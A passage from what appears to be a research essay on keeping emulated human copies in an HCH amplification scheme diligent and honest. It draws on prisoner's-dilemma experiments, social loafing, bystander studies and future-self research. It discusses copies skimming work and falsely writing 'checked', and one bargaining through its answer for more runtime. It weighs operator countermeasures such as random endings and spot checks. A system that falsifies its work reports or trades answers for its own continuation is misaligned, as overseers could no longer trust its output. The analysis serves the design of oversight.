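Suppose a copy of Hugh and a copy of Ann, a statistician, swap calculations every hour. Each can check the other's work properly or glance at it and write "looks fine". If both check properly, they get 3 points each. If both glance, they get 1 each. If one glances while the other checks, the one who glanced gets 5, for having both a rest and reliable work, and the other gets 0. Checking properly is cooperating, and glancing is defecting.

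In a single round, Hugh's copy scores higher by glancing than by checking, whatever Ann's copy does. He gets 5 points instead of 3 if she checks, and 1 instead of 0 if she doesn't. The same is true for her, so two self-interested players get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by both checking.

Playing repeatedly lets each player punish the other for glancing, but this doesn't solve the problem if both know they will play exactly ten rounds. Nobody can punish anyone after the tenth round, so both will glance in it. Nothing that happens in the ninth round can change that, so they have no reason to check properly in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round and each one before it. Game theorists call this backward induction. The players finish with 10 points each instead of 30, and the same argument applies to a thousand rounds.

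Backward induction needs a last round to start from. Suppose instead that after every round there is a probability δ of another one, and that each player checks properly until the other glances, then never checks again. Cooperating throughout is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Glancing now earns 5 points, followed by 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

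δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With δ at 0.5, the game lasts two rounds on average. So, in theory, two selfish people can keep cooperating in a game that will probably end within a couple of rounds, but not in one they know will last exactly a thousand. Passing the threshold only makes cooperation possible, though. If each expects the other to glance, both will glance, however long the game lasts.

### Known and random endings in the laboratory

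In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) tested this theory on 390 students in Los Angeles, who played for money. In some sessions, students played exactly four rounds with each partner. In others, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round, with a three-in-four chance of another round, so games lasted four rounds on average. The table shows the percentage who cooperated, leaving out the first three games, when most of the learning took place.

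| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, four rounds on average | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
| Known, exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |

Students who knew they were in their fourth and last round cooperated about as often as students in single-round games, where about 10% cooperated. Students who knew when the game would end also cooperated less from the start. Players seem to expect this. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked people to predict their partners' choices. The predictions were generally accurate, and people expected play to develop differently when the ending was known.

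Dal Bó also tested the threshold. He set the chance of another round at 0.5 and used two sets of payoffs, for which the formula above gives thresholds of 0.54 and 0.45. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set, where the chance was just below the threshold, and in 19% with the second, where it was just above.

Even 19% is low. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), each person played between 23 and 77 games with random endings. With experience, cooperation fell to low levels where theory rules it out, but even experienced players often failed to cooperate where theory allows it.

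### Why people cooperate for longer than the theory predicts

In Selten and Stoecker's *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986), 35 people each played 25 games of ten rounds. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end, although backward induction predicts no cooperation at all when the ending is known.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues explained in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) how even selfish players might do this. Suppose Hugh's copy thinks Ann's copy may be the sort of person who cooperates until someone lets her down. If he glances in the second round, he gains 2 points at once but loses her cooperation in the remaining eight. He does better to act like a decent person and keep his reputation. Near the end he has little left to lose, so he glances in the last round or two.

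In a simplified version of the game, whether Hugh's copy should cooperate depends heavily on the number of rounds. He and Ann's copy can each either cooperate until the other defects or defect throughout. Over N rounds, cooperating earns him 2N − 4 more points than defecting if she is a cooperator, and 1 point less if she is a defector. He should therefore cooperate if the chance that she is a cooperator is at least 1/(2N − 3), which is about 6% for ten rounds and a third for three. With two rounds he has to be certain that she is a cooperator, and with one round he should defect regardless.

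In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation theory by controlling whether players could build reputations and what they believed about their opponents. The results fitted the theory well. But their players began to defect later as they gained experience, while Selten and Stoecker's players began to defect earlier.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reconciled the two results in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* by reanalysing five earlier experiments and running a new one. Beginners switch between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they learn to cooperate up to some chosen round and then stop, which removes many early defections. The round they choose also moves earlier, but slowly. After thirty games of one eight-round version, nearly 90% of players still cooperated in the first round.

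Embrey and colleagues also compared an eight-round game with a four-round game whose payoffs made cooperation about equally attractive, and found similar first-round cooperation in both. Longer games therefore seem to encourage cooperation because people have more to gain from it, not because they find it hard to reason backwards through many rounds. This is reassuring if Hugh is a mathematician and could easily follow that reasoning, but it also suggests that extra rounds will not help if the copy has nothing to gain from them.

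Some people keep cooperating even when they earn less by doing so. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played about twenty ten-round games a day for twenty weekdays. For about a week, players defected earlier and earlier, and then this trend stopped. Thirty-six players kept cooperating for as long as their partners did, through the tenth round, although they earned less than the others from the second day onwards. Some said they cared about the other player or would have felt guilty about defecting first. Others thought cooperating would pay in the long run, and some gave no reason.

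These 36 people are the best evidence that someone can behave well in a last round. Many of the others looked just as reliable at first but did not stay that way after several days, so a test lasting one afternoon would have counted too many people as reliable. If about 38% of candidates are reliable in this way, and the trait is unrelated to judgement and willingness, requiring it too would raise the number of candidates needed for the earlier search from about 15,000 to about 40,000.

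Copies have one advantage over these players. Much of the decline in cooperation came from experience, as people learned that others would let them down, and a copy that starts from a saved state lacks that experience unless the saved state includes it. In Dal Bó's single-round games, about 26% of students cooperated in their first paid game and about 6% in their tenth. A fresh copy is always in the position of a student playing the first game. But even the most reliable players cooperated only until their partner defected. If Hugh's copy believes the operators tricked him into the room, he may decide that they defected first.

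### Last terms and last chances

Politicians who cannot run for re-election provide evidence from outside the laboratory. The economists Timothy Besley and Anne Case (1995) studied American governors between 1950 and 1986 and found that taxes and spending tended to be higher when a term limit barred the governor from running again. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) used audits of Brazilian local governments to measure corruption and found that mayors who could run for re-election misappropriated 27% less than those who could not.

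The Brazilian figure probably overstates the danger, because a mayor can enjoy stolen money after he leaves office and a copy can't. The American result is also hard to interpret, since a governor who raises taxes in his last term may be neglecting the voters or doing what he always thought was right. A copy in its last hour might similarly tell the city council that the council's favourite project is a waste of money, which the original would hesitate to say because he has to go on living in the city.

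*Cheating at the end to avoid regret* (Effron, Bryan and Murnighan, 2015) provides the most direct evidence on honesty. More than 2,500 people had a short series of chances to cheat, with little or no risk of getting caught. The odds of cheating were almost three times higher at the end of the series than earlier.

Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat at the End* describes an experiment in which people tossed a coin at home and received a small prize whenever they reported guessing it correctly. Those who expected seven tosses were fairly honest until the seventh, when about two-thirds reported a correct guess. Since half should have guessed correctly by luck, about a third of those who guessed wrongly must have lied. People who expected ten tosses stayed honest until the tenth. In another experiment, temporary workers read essays and billed for their time. On the last essay,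 they claimed at least 25% more time than they had spent.

The researchers think this happened because people expected to regret passing up their last chance to cheat. Kellogg Insight's *Employees Are More Likely to Cheat on Their Way out the Door* (2016) describes a variation in which people who had finished their seven tosses unexpectedly got an eighth. Cheating rose on the seventh toss and fell on the eighth, which would be surprising if people had just run out of self-control or got used to lying.

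If regret causes the effect, it may be weaker in a copy who ends as soon as he answers, because he will have no time to feel foolish. But every chance he gets is a last chance, and he might want to avoid wasting his only hour as strongly as the coin tossers wanted their prize. There seems to be no independent replication of the finding, and the data suggested that it may hold only for series of fewer than twenty chances.

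### A copy that answers once

A copy in HCH gives one answer and stops, so its first round is also its last. In theory, a selfish copy will defect. Results from experiments with single-round games vary widely. Only about 10% of Dal Bó's students cooperated once they had some experience, but Mao and colleagues report that 40% to 60% of players usually cooperate in other experiments. These figures are weak evidence of how Hugh would behave. His copies will probably behave alike, so the designer should expect nearly all of them to cooperate or nearly none.

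A copy's incentive to defect also depends on what it would gain. Players in laboratory games earn money, and the students in Dal Bó's experiment took home about $19 each. A copy with an hour to live has nothing to spend money on, so it would be hard to bribe, but it could take time for itself. For example, it could write "no progress" after five minutes and spend the rest of the hour remembering a holiday.

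The games are a poor guide to this temptation because players choose by pressing a button, so cooperating takes no more effort than defecting. Someone who would give up a dollar to be fair to a stranger might still not spend his last hour on tedious algebra. The essay experiment did involve work, but its result is about what people billed, not how carefully they read.

The copy might also use its answer to plead for itself, since the answer is the only thing it can send out of the room. A plain request for more time would do little harm, because the copy above could see that it was not a proof. It would be worse if the copy offered a bargain, claiming that it had found the proof and would explain it tomorrow if somebody ran it then. The copy above could not tell whether this was true. Operators could discourage such offers by setting a firm rule that nothing in an answer can change how long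 its author runs, and telling every copy about the rule. They could also give the copy somewhere else to put a personal message.

Several things might still keep the copy honest. Hugh may be someone who would be ashamed to hand in careless work even if nobody ever found out. His copy may be loyal to the original, whose name is on the answer and who will face the consequences. Or the copy may care about the result. Suppose careful work would raise the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 90%. A copy who cares only about the result and his own comfort will do the work if he values that 30-point increase more than an hour's rest.

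A designer can change both sides of that comparison. Telling the copy who needs the answer makes the answer more valuable to him, and giving him free time makes further rest less valuable. Murnighan, one of the researchers on the cheating study, suggests letting people on a two-week job go home at one o'clock on the last day, so that they feel less need to take a bonus for themselves. He has not tested this, but it would be easy to try. Giving each copy ten free minutes in his hour would require 20% more copies to do the same work.

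### Random endings, uncertain workloads and reputation

A random ending is the remedy with the most experimental support. After each answer, the operators would roll a die to decide whether the copy gets another question. In Dal Bó's experiment, a random ending more than tripled cooperation in the fourth round, although about two-thirds of the students still defected.

It only works if somebody can recognise careless work and respond to it. Suppose Ann's copy notices a glance with probability d and then stops cooperating for good. With the same payoffs as before, the chance of another round must be at least

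δ ≥ 1/(1 + d).

If she always notices, the threshold is 50%. If she notices one time in ten, it is 91%, or an average of eleven rounds. If she notices one time in a hundred, it is 99%, or about 101 rounds. At an hour per round, the copy would then have to live for more than four days. HCH is meant for questions whose answers are hard to check, so the chance that she notices may often be small.

The later rounds must also contain something the copy wants, such as interesting problems, company or better retirement terms. A copy that would rather stop has little reason to protect its future. A copy that knows the operators shut everything down at six o'clock also knows roughly which round will be the last. Longer runs also conflict with the design of HCH, where each question is supposed to go to a fresh copy that knows nothing about the others.

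Operators could instead fix the number of tasks without telling the copy what it is. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* proves that cooperation becomes possible when the number of rounds is even slightly short of common knowledge. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the number, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The proof covers what rational players could do, and real players may need much more uncertainty. The surprise eighth toss did reduce cheating, but the people who got it had already cheated on the seventh.

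This remedy fails if the copy can work out the number. He may remember it from the contract Hugh signed, or guess it from the clock or the size of the task. To avoid deceiving him, the operators would also have to give some copies more than one task. They could do this easily by picking half the copies at random and asking each a follow-up question about one step of his proof. A copy who had skimmed that step would have to admit it or invent something.

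A long series of unchecked tasks carries its own risk, which is that occasional cheating becomes constant. In a small pilot for Reeck and Ariely's *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (2025), students saw patterns of dots and reported which side had more, but earned ten times as much for answering "right" as for answering "left". Nineteen of the 36 eventually gave the better-paid answer every time, starting on average around the 41st of 100 trials. They also answered faster from then on, as if they had stopped looking. An unchecked copy might likewise skim one difficult step at first and eventually skim everything.

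The last remedy doesn't change the copy's run, but makes someone else's reputation depend on its work. If Hugh's copies do poor work, customers could stop hiring Hugh, the original, or pay him less. This requires the copy to care what happens to him. It fails if the copy resents him for sending it there, or if nobody can tell which answers were careless. It could also make a copy with nothing to lose less candid, because it may protect Hugh's reputation by not telling the council things it doesn't want to hear.

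All the copies could also share a reputation, as the employees of a firm do. Good work today would earn tomorrow's copies longer breaks or a better retirement. Since the copies behave alike, operators could learn a lot about all of them by checking a few. But each copy may feel that one careless answer among a billion will not affect the record. A shared reputation also works only if there are future copies to benefit from it. If everyone knows that the project will close on Friday, Friday's copies have no successors to protect. Thursday's copies can then expect Friday's to be careless no matter how well Thursday's work, and the same backward induction applies to days instead of rounds.

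If a copy gives only one answer, the designer should therefore rely mainly on choosing someone who behaves well in a last round, and add random follow-up questions where somebody can judge the replies. If each copy can take many questions, it becomes worthwhile to end its run at a random point, provided the operators check often enough that the copy expects someone to notice if it skims a page.

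## Effort and responsibility among many identical contributors

A copy of Hugh who expects someone to check his page may still skim it if he knows that a hundred other copies have the same page, because he can tell himself that the answer will be right without him. This could lead to social loafing (reduced effort in a group) or diffusion of responsibility (feeling less obliged to act because others could). Most experiments on both used groups of fewer than ten strangers, so their results may not apply to a billion copies of one man.

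### Shouting alone and in company

In the late nineteenth century Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, had people pull on a rope. One person alone pulled with a force of about 63 kilograms. Eight together pulled with 248, less than half the total expected from eight people pulling separately. They may have been trying less hard, but they may also have pulled at slightly different moments or in slightly different directions.

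In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) separated these explanations by having students shout. In their first experiment, groups of six men clapped or cheered as loudly as they could for five seconds at a time. Pairs produced 71% of the sound pressure that two people would have produced separately, and groups of six produced 40% of what six would have. But sound waves partly cancel one another, so it was unclear how much of the loss came from reduced effort.

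In the second experiment, 36 students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a loud recording of people shouting, so they could not hear themselves or each other. A voice announced who was to shout on each trial. Sometimes the experimenters switched one student's headphones to a different track, which told him that one other person or all five would shout with him, while everyone else heard that he would shout alone. Latané and colleagues called this a pseudogroup. The meter recorded only his voice, so poor coordination could not affect the result.

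Students who were shouting alone but believed one other person was shouting with them were 82% as loud as when they knew they were alone. Those who believed five others were shouting with them were 74% as loud. In real groups, loudness per person fell to 66% in pairs and 36% in groups of six. Reduced effort therefore accounted for 18 of the 34 percentage points lost in pairs, and 26 of the 64 lost in groups of six.

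Latané and colleagues fitted a curve to the pseudogroup results, in which effort falls with the 0.14 power of the group's size. The curve implies that a member of a group of 101 would work about half as hard as he would alone, and a copy in cousin_it's tree about a twentieth as hard. Neither estimate is reliable, because the curve was fitted only to group sizes of one, two and six. The results for small groups may be more useful to a designer. The first imagined companion reduced effort by 18 percentage points and the next four by only 8 more, so cutting a hundred duplicates to five might raise effort less than cutting two to one.

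Steven Karau and Kipling Williams pooled 78 studies of social loafing in 1993 and found that people tried harder alone than in groups, by an average of about 0.44 standard deviations. With a difference that size, someone working alone tries harder than a randomly chosen group member about 62% of the time. In the shouting experiments, students shouted alone on some trials and together on others, so they may have held back in groups to save energy for the trials that would show their individual scores. A copy with only one task has no later trial to save energy for.

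### Work that nobody else will do

People loaf on mental tasks as well as physical ones. Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, reviewed experiments in which people loafed when they solved mazes, judged editorials or watched a screen for signals. The simplest remedy is to let people know that someone can identify their contribution. This can eliminate loafing, although worrying about evaluation can also make people less creative.

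Identifying each contribution may be a weak remedy for a copy. People care about being identified because it brings them credit or blame, and a copy that ends at six o'clock will not exist to receive either. HCH also already identifies each contribution, since every answer comes from one copy and goes to the copy that asked.

In a 1982 experiment by Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty, which Shepperd describes, students watched for signals on a screen divided into quarters. Some believed three other people were watching the same quarter, while others believed they had a quarter to themselves. Errors increased only when the work was both anonymous and shared. Students with their own quarter stayed alert even when nobody would know what they had missed. A copy with his own part of the work could have the same reason to stay alert, because that reason doesn't depend on what happens to him afterwards.

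In another experiment by Harkins and Petty, students listed uses for an object, alone or as part of an anonymous group of nine. Group members listed fewer uses than solo workers for a knife, but not for a detached doorknob. The researchers thought people kept trying with the doorknob because they expected others to struggle with it. If the researchers were right, truthfully telling a copy that its lemma is hard might help it keep trying.

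People also work harder if they care about the group's result. Students at a secretarial school typed more slowly when researchers pooled their output with three randomly chosen classmates' output, but tended to type faster when the other three were friends. Copies of Hugh might feel more loyal to one another than strangers do, although they will never have met.

Making each person's work identifiable doesn't help much if he thinks it is unnecessary. Kerr and Bruun (1983), in *Dispensability of member effort and group motivation losses*, recorded every member's performance. In some groups only the best member's performance counted, and in others only the worst. Able students tried harder when the best counted, and less able students tried harder when the worst did. Under both rules, people tried less as the group grew.

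In a search for a proof, only the best performance counts. Suppose each of fifty copies has an independent 10% chance of finding the proof in an hour. The chance that at least one finds it is 99.5%. A particular copy's work makes the difference only if he succeeds and the other 49 fail, which happens about 0.06% of the time.

People's expectations of their partners can also raise or lower their effort. In another experiment by Kerr, people worked less hard when a capable partner seemed to be coasting, apparently because they didn't want to be taken for suckers. Williams and Karau later found that people who expected little from a partner worked harder to make up for it, if they cared about the outcome. Hugh's copy and his partners were all the same man an hour ago, so if he is tempted to skim, he has good reason to suspect that they are too.

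### Who reports the mistake

A copy may also notice something wrong that nobody asked him about. Suppose a hundred copies are checking a calculation, and the drug dose given in the question looks ten times too high. Each could stop to write a warning or assume that another copy will.

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, created a similar situation. Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom about the difficulties of college life. The other voices were recordings, and in one of them the speaker began to choke and beg for help as if having a seizure. Among students who thought only they could hear him, 11 of 13 (85%) went for help before the voice cut out. The figure was 16 of 26 (62%) among those who believed one other person was listening, and 4 of 13 (31%) among those who believed four were.

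The groups were small, but the arrangement was much like a tree of copies, because nobody could see what the others were doing or talk to them about it. Many of those who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked afterwards whether the man was all right, so they weren't indifferent. Students who thought others were listening said that this had made no difference to them, so a copy's own account of whether the other copies affect him may be unreliable. Personality tests didn't predict who would help, which makes it harder to choose a volunteer for his readiness to help.

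The man's chance of getting help is a separate matter. If each of n listeners independently helps with probability P, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ.

Using the students' figures, the chance that at least one listener helps is 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. The extra listeners almost exactly made up for each listener's lower willingness to help.

Later research mostly supports the original finding. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that people were less likely to help when others were present, by about a third of a standard deviation. The important exception was dangerous emergencies, where the effect was weaker. The British Psychological Society describes an earlier experiment by Fischer in which a man became violent towards a woman. When the man was small and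 skinny, 50% of people went to help her if they were alone, but only 6% did if someone was sitting with them. When he was large, 44% helped if they were alone and 40% if they were not. A copy may therefore be more likely to report the dose if the question makes clear that a patient could die.

Outside the laboratory, victims usually get help. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues watched security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander stepped in to calm things down in 91% of them. On average, about 16 people were present and about four intervened. The odds that someone would intervene rose by about 10% with each additional bystander. The footage can't show whether any of these people would have been more willing to act if they had been the only bystander.

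A crowd in the street is safer partly because the people in it differ. Most may hang back while someone who is unusually brave or has broken up fights before steps in. Copies of Hugh lack that variety. If they all react alike and the chance that Hugh would speak up is 31%, the chance of getting any warning is also 31%, whether there are five copies or a hundred. The operators could make giving warnings part of every copy's job by ending each question with a box for anything that looks wrong.

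### One vote in 101

A vote among copies raises the same problem. Suppose the designer puts a yes-or-no question to 101 copies and takes the majority answer. Each copy is right 70% of the time if he works carefully, and we can assume for the moment that their errors are independent. One copy's vote decides the result only if the other hundred split evenly. The probability of that is

C(100, 50) × 0.7⁵⁰ × 0.3⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000013,

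where C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose which fifty are right. It is about 1 in 77,000.

If one of the 101 copies slackens and his accuracy drops to 60%, the majority will get only about one more question wrong in every 770,000. An hour of careful work is therefore worthwhile to him only if he values a right answer from the majority more than 770,000 hours of rest. But if all 101 slacken in the same way, the majority will get about one question in 48 wrong, instead of one in 77,000.

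The others' carelessness would also make his vote more important. If the other hundred are each right 60% of the time, they split evenly in about one vote out of 97, so he has roughly 800 times as much reason to be careful as he had before. This fits the finding that people worked harder when they expected little from a partner.

The assumption of independence is wrong, however, for copies who receive the same question. If the emulations run on deterministic hardware with the same input, all 101 will return the same answer, word for word, and the designer will learn no more than he would from one copy. Small random differences would make them diverge, but they would still share Hugh's education and his misunderstandings.

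Voting can then make things worse. Suppose Hugh knows the subject well for 60% of the questions, and each copy gets those right 90% of the time. For the other 40% he misremembers a theorem, and each copy is right only 40% of the time. A single copy is still right on 70% of questions overall, because 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. The majority is almost always right on the familiar questions, but it is right only about 2% of the time on the others. Its overall accuracy is

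0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 2% ≈ 61%,

which is worse than asking one copy.

The copies also split evenly more often in this example, so one vote decides about 1 case in 240. A copy who skims because he thinks his vote decides only 1 case in 77,000 badly underestimates its effect. If careful reading would raise each copy's accuracy on the confusing questions from 40% to 60%, the majority's accuracy on them would rise from 2% to 98%. Nearly all of that gain depends on many copies reading carefully.

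### Whether one copy's choice settles the rest

Copies who think alike may have a reason to work that strangers lack. The other hundred have Hugh's character, the same page and the same temptation to skim, so if one of them decides to skim, he should expect that most of the others have too.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality in his *Scientific American* column in 1983. He argued that perfectly rational players who know that the others are equally rational must all reach the same conclusion. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, they will therefore all cooperate or all defect, and since everyone does better if all cooperate, they should cooperate. He tried this with twenty friends, who each made a single choice to use against all nineteen others. Fourteen defected and scored 43 points each, while the six who cooperated scored 15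 each. Everyone would have scored 57 if they had all cooperated. His friends could reasonably doubt that the others would follow his argument, but a copy who finds it convincing has less reason to doubt that the other copies will too.

A causal decision theorist, who judges an act only by what it brings about, would disagree. Hugh's copy can't influence the copies in the other rooms. If they work carefully, the vote will almost certainly come out right without him, and if they don't, he can improve it only slightly. His own hard work would be evidence that they are working hard too, but it wouldn't cause them to, just as pushing up a barometer's needle doesn't improve the weather.

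The two views lead to very different decisions. If the copy treats his choice as settling everyone's, an hour of care is worth it when he values a right answer more than 48 hours of his own rest. If he also minds the rest that the other hundred give up, the threshold rises to about 4,800 hours. On the causal view, it is 770,000 hours. The copies needn't be perfectly alike for this to matter. If his decision to skim raises his estimate of the chance that all the others skim by one percentage point, the expected loss of accuracy is about 160 times what his own vote could cause.

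Philosophers are divided over a similar case called Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 39% of respondents favoured taking both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 31% favoured taking only one. A designer can ask candidates which they would choose, but a copy may find the causal argument more persuasive once it is tired of algebra.

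Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, expects emulations to take the non-causal view more seriously than people do. For us, a prisoner's dilemma against a replica is a thought experiment, and some people deny that anyone could set one up. With emulations, an operator could make 19 copies of one woman and have all 20 play. Oesterheld thinks that near-copies would often deal with one another and quickly learn to use their similarity, but he also gives reasons why this may not matter much in practice. A copy that lasts an hour has no time to learn such a habit, so operators would have to start it from a state saved after the emulation had thought the argument through.

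Identical twins are the nearest thing to copies among living people. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had twins play the prisoner's dilemma and found that identical twins cooperated more than fraternal twins. This is mildly encouraging, but it is poor evidence that they reasoned as Hofstadter recommends. A twin may cooperate because she is fond of her sister, trusts her or will have to deal with her afterwards. Hugh's copies can't count on years together, although each knows the others' thoughts better than any twin could.

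Choosing alike is a disadvantage when only a few copies need to act. Hofstadter imagined offering a fortune to twenty people, on condition that exactly one of them claimed it. His solution was for each person to claim it with a probability of one in twenty. The hundred copies who notice the wrong dose could similarly each write a detailed warning with 5% probability, which would produce five warnings on average and leave only a 0.6% chance of none. They would need a truly random source, because copies in the same state that run the same random-number program will all get the same number.

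### Duplicates or separate subquestions

HCH normally gives each copy its own subquestion, which should encourage effort. In *Motivation Gains on Divisible Conjunctive Group Tasks*, Larson, Bihary and Egan gave people a strenuous test of physical persistence, either as an individual task or as a critical part of a task for a team of two. People tried harder in the team, probably because it could not succeed without them.

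A copy in a large tree may doubt that he is necessary, because copies in other branches could be working on the same result. The operators would have to check for duplicates before telling a copy that nobody else has his question. They could also explain what the copy above him can't finish without his answer.

When each copy works on a different part of a problem, no other copy is there to catch its mistakes. Suppose a problem has ten parts, all of which must be right, and a copy working alone gets a part right 90% of the time. The designer could give each part to one copy, or to three copies and take the majority answer. The table shows the chance of getting all ten parts right. "Shared errors" means that the three copies working on a part are always right or wrong together.

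| Arrangement | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One copy for each part, 90% accurate | 35% | 35% |
| Three copies for each part, still 90% accurate | 75% | 35% |
| Three copies for each part, slackening to 85% | 53% | 20% |

Three copies are better than one, even when they loaf, if their errors are independent. When the copies share the same errors, the extra ones add nothing, and any loafing makes the answer worse. Plain duplicates are therefore most useful for work such as long arithmetic, where most mistakes are slips and random differences between copies can make the slips independent.

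If Hugh might misunderstand a question, the three copies should do different jobs. One could try to prove the claim, another could look for a counterexample, and the third could test it on particular numbers. Each would know that nobody else was doing his part, and a theorem that Hugh misremembers would be less likely to mislead all three.

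## Honesty and patience without a future self

When each copy works on its own part of a problem, nobody else is likely to notice if one writes "checked" beside a page it hasn't read. An employee who did this would have to worry about being found out later, but a copy that ends at six o'clock that day would not. Psychologists have found that people who feel little connection to the person they will be in ten years are more willing to lie and cheat. A copy with no later self might therefore be even less honest. But it also has less to gain from most lies, and may find some awkward truths easier to tell because it has no future.

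### Feeling close to a later self

Parfit argued that identity matters less than psychological connection. A person's hopes, plans and ideals change over the years, so he is less connected to his self in the distant future than to his self next week. Parfit thought it could not be irrational to care less about a later self because of this weaker connection.

Psychologists predicted from this that people will give up more now for a later self they feel close to. To measure that closeness, which they call future self-continuity, they show people seven pairs of circles. In each pair, one circle stands for the current self and the other for the self in ten years. The circles are separate or barely touching in the first pair and overlap almost completely in the last. People pick the pair that best shows how similar they feel to their future selves.

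In 2009 Hal Ersner-Hershfield (now Hal Hershfield) and his colleagues gave this test to 155 adults around San Francisco. Those who felt more similar to their future selves had more savings and property, with a correlation of 0.34, or 0.23 after adjusting for age. UCLA Anderson Review describes a larger study by Hershfield, Craig Brimhall and Susan Kerbel, which used a government survey of about 6,400 Americans. People who expected to stay much the same again had greater financial well-being, but adjusting for income, education, financial knowledge and similar differences removed about two-thirds of the link. A secure income may also lead people to expect to change less.

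Other researchers have tried to strengthen the connection. In *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (2011), Hershfield and his colleagues showed people realistic computer images of themselves in old age, sometimes in virtual reality. In all four studies, people who saw these images became more willing to take a later reward over an immediate one. In *Saving for retirement* (2023), Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues tried this with customers of a Mexican bank, who received text messages inviting them to see how they might look at 60. The photos encouraged people to pay into their pensions.

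In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Bartels and Urminsky (2011) changed people's beliefs about their connection to their future selves. They approached 141 students a week or two before graduation. Some read that graduation radically changes a person's core identity, and others read that identity hardly changes after adolescence. The students then chose between a $120 gift certificate the following week and a larger one in a year, knowing that one student would actually receive the chosen certificate. Those who read that graduation changes identity wanted an average of $67 extra to wait, compared with $51 for the others, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

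In another of their experiments, 97 students judged how easily they could think of reasons they would stay the same over the next year. Half considered giving two reasons and half ten, which sounds harder. The ten-reason group felt slightly less connected to their future selves. They valued $100 in a year at about $48 now, compared with about $65 for the other group.

That result calls for caution, because a small change in feeling seems to have made a large difference to patience. FORRT's *To Know and to Care*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists a failed 2026 attempt to repeat a related finding from Bartels and Urminsky (2015). Reminding people what else they could buy with their money made them less willing to spend it, as expected, but how connected they felt to their future selves made no difference.

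### Lying and cheating

The main evidence on honesty comes from *Short horizons and tempting situations* (Hershfield, Cohen and Thompson, 2012). In two surveys, of 147 and 214 adults, people who felt less similar to their future selves were somewhat more willing to make unethical business decisions, such as selling a profitable food they knew was unhealthy. The correlations were about 0.2.

The researchers then gave the circles test to 176 students and invited those with the highest scores (the connected students) and the lowest (the disconnected students) to a laboratory session. Among those who signed up, 73% of the connected students came, compared with 50% of the disconnected students. The researchers counted not showing up as a broken promise. Some of those who came could send a message to a stranger. Telling the truth would earn the student $5 and the stranger $15, and lying would reverse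 the amounts. Ten of the 13 disconnected students lied, compared with 5 of the 14 connected students. The difference would not have been statistically significant if one fewer disconnected student had lied.

In a further study, 117 students were told to solve word puzzles in order and pay themselves for each one they solved. The second puzzle was practically impossible, so anyone who claimed to have solved more than one had almost certainly cheated. Cheating correlated at −0.33 with future self-continuity, about as strongly as it did with a personality measure of honesty and humility.

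Nobody risked punishment for cheating at the puzzles or lying to the stranger. The only later consequence was feeling bad about it, and Hershfield and colleagues suggest that people who feel close to their future selves can anticipate that guilt. To test whether this connection causes honesty, they asked 86 adults to write either about how they would stay the same over the next ten years or about what the world would be like by then. Those who wrote about themselves disapproved more strongly of lies and bribes in negotiations, by about 0.44 standard deviations. But the result only just reached statistical significance, and the writing had barely changed how connected people felt to their future selves, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

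Writing a letter to one's future self also seemed to work at first. In *Vividness of the Future Self Predicts Delinquency* (2013), Jean-Louis van Gelder, Hershfield and Loran Nordgren had people write to themselves either 3 months or 20 years in the future and then say what they would do if tempted to break the law. Those who wrote to the more distant self made fewer delinquent choices. In a second study, people who met an aged version of themselves in virtual reality were less likely to cheat afterwards.

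Quinten (2020), in *Continuity with Future Selves in Delinquent, Financial, and Health-Related Decision Making*, repeated the letter experiment with 314 people and a similar one about risky investments with 463. The published version, *Letters to our Future Selves* (2020), questions whether the letters had any effect in either experiment.

More vivid methods have done better. Van Gelder, Luciano and colleagues (2015) sent 133 school pupils messages from an avatar of their future or present self. Those with the future avatar reported less delinquency afterwards. *Episodic Future Thinking about the Ideal Self* describes two experiments in which people who imagined events in the life of the person they hoped to become were less inclined to cheat. These methods would be hard to use on a copy. An operator could truthfully show it a picture of the original at 60, but it might find the picture upsetting.

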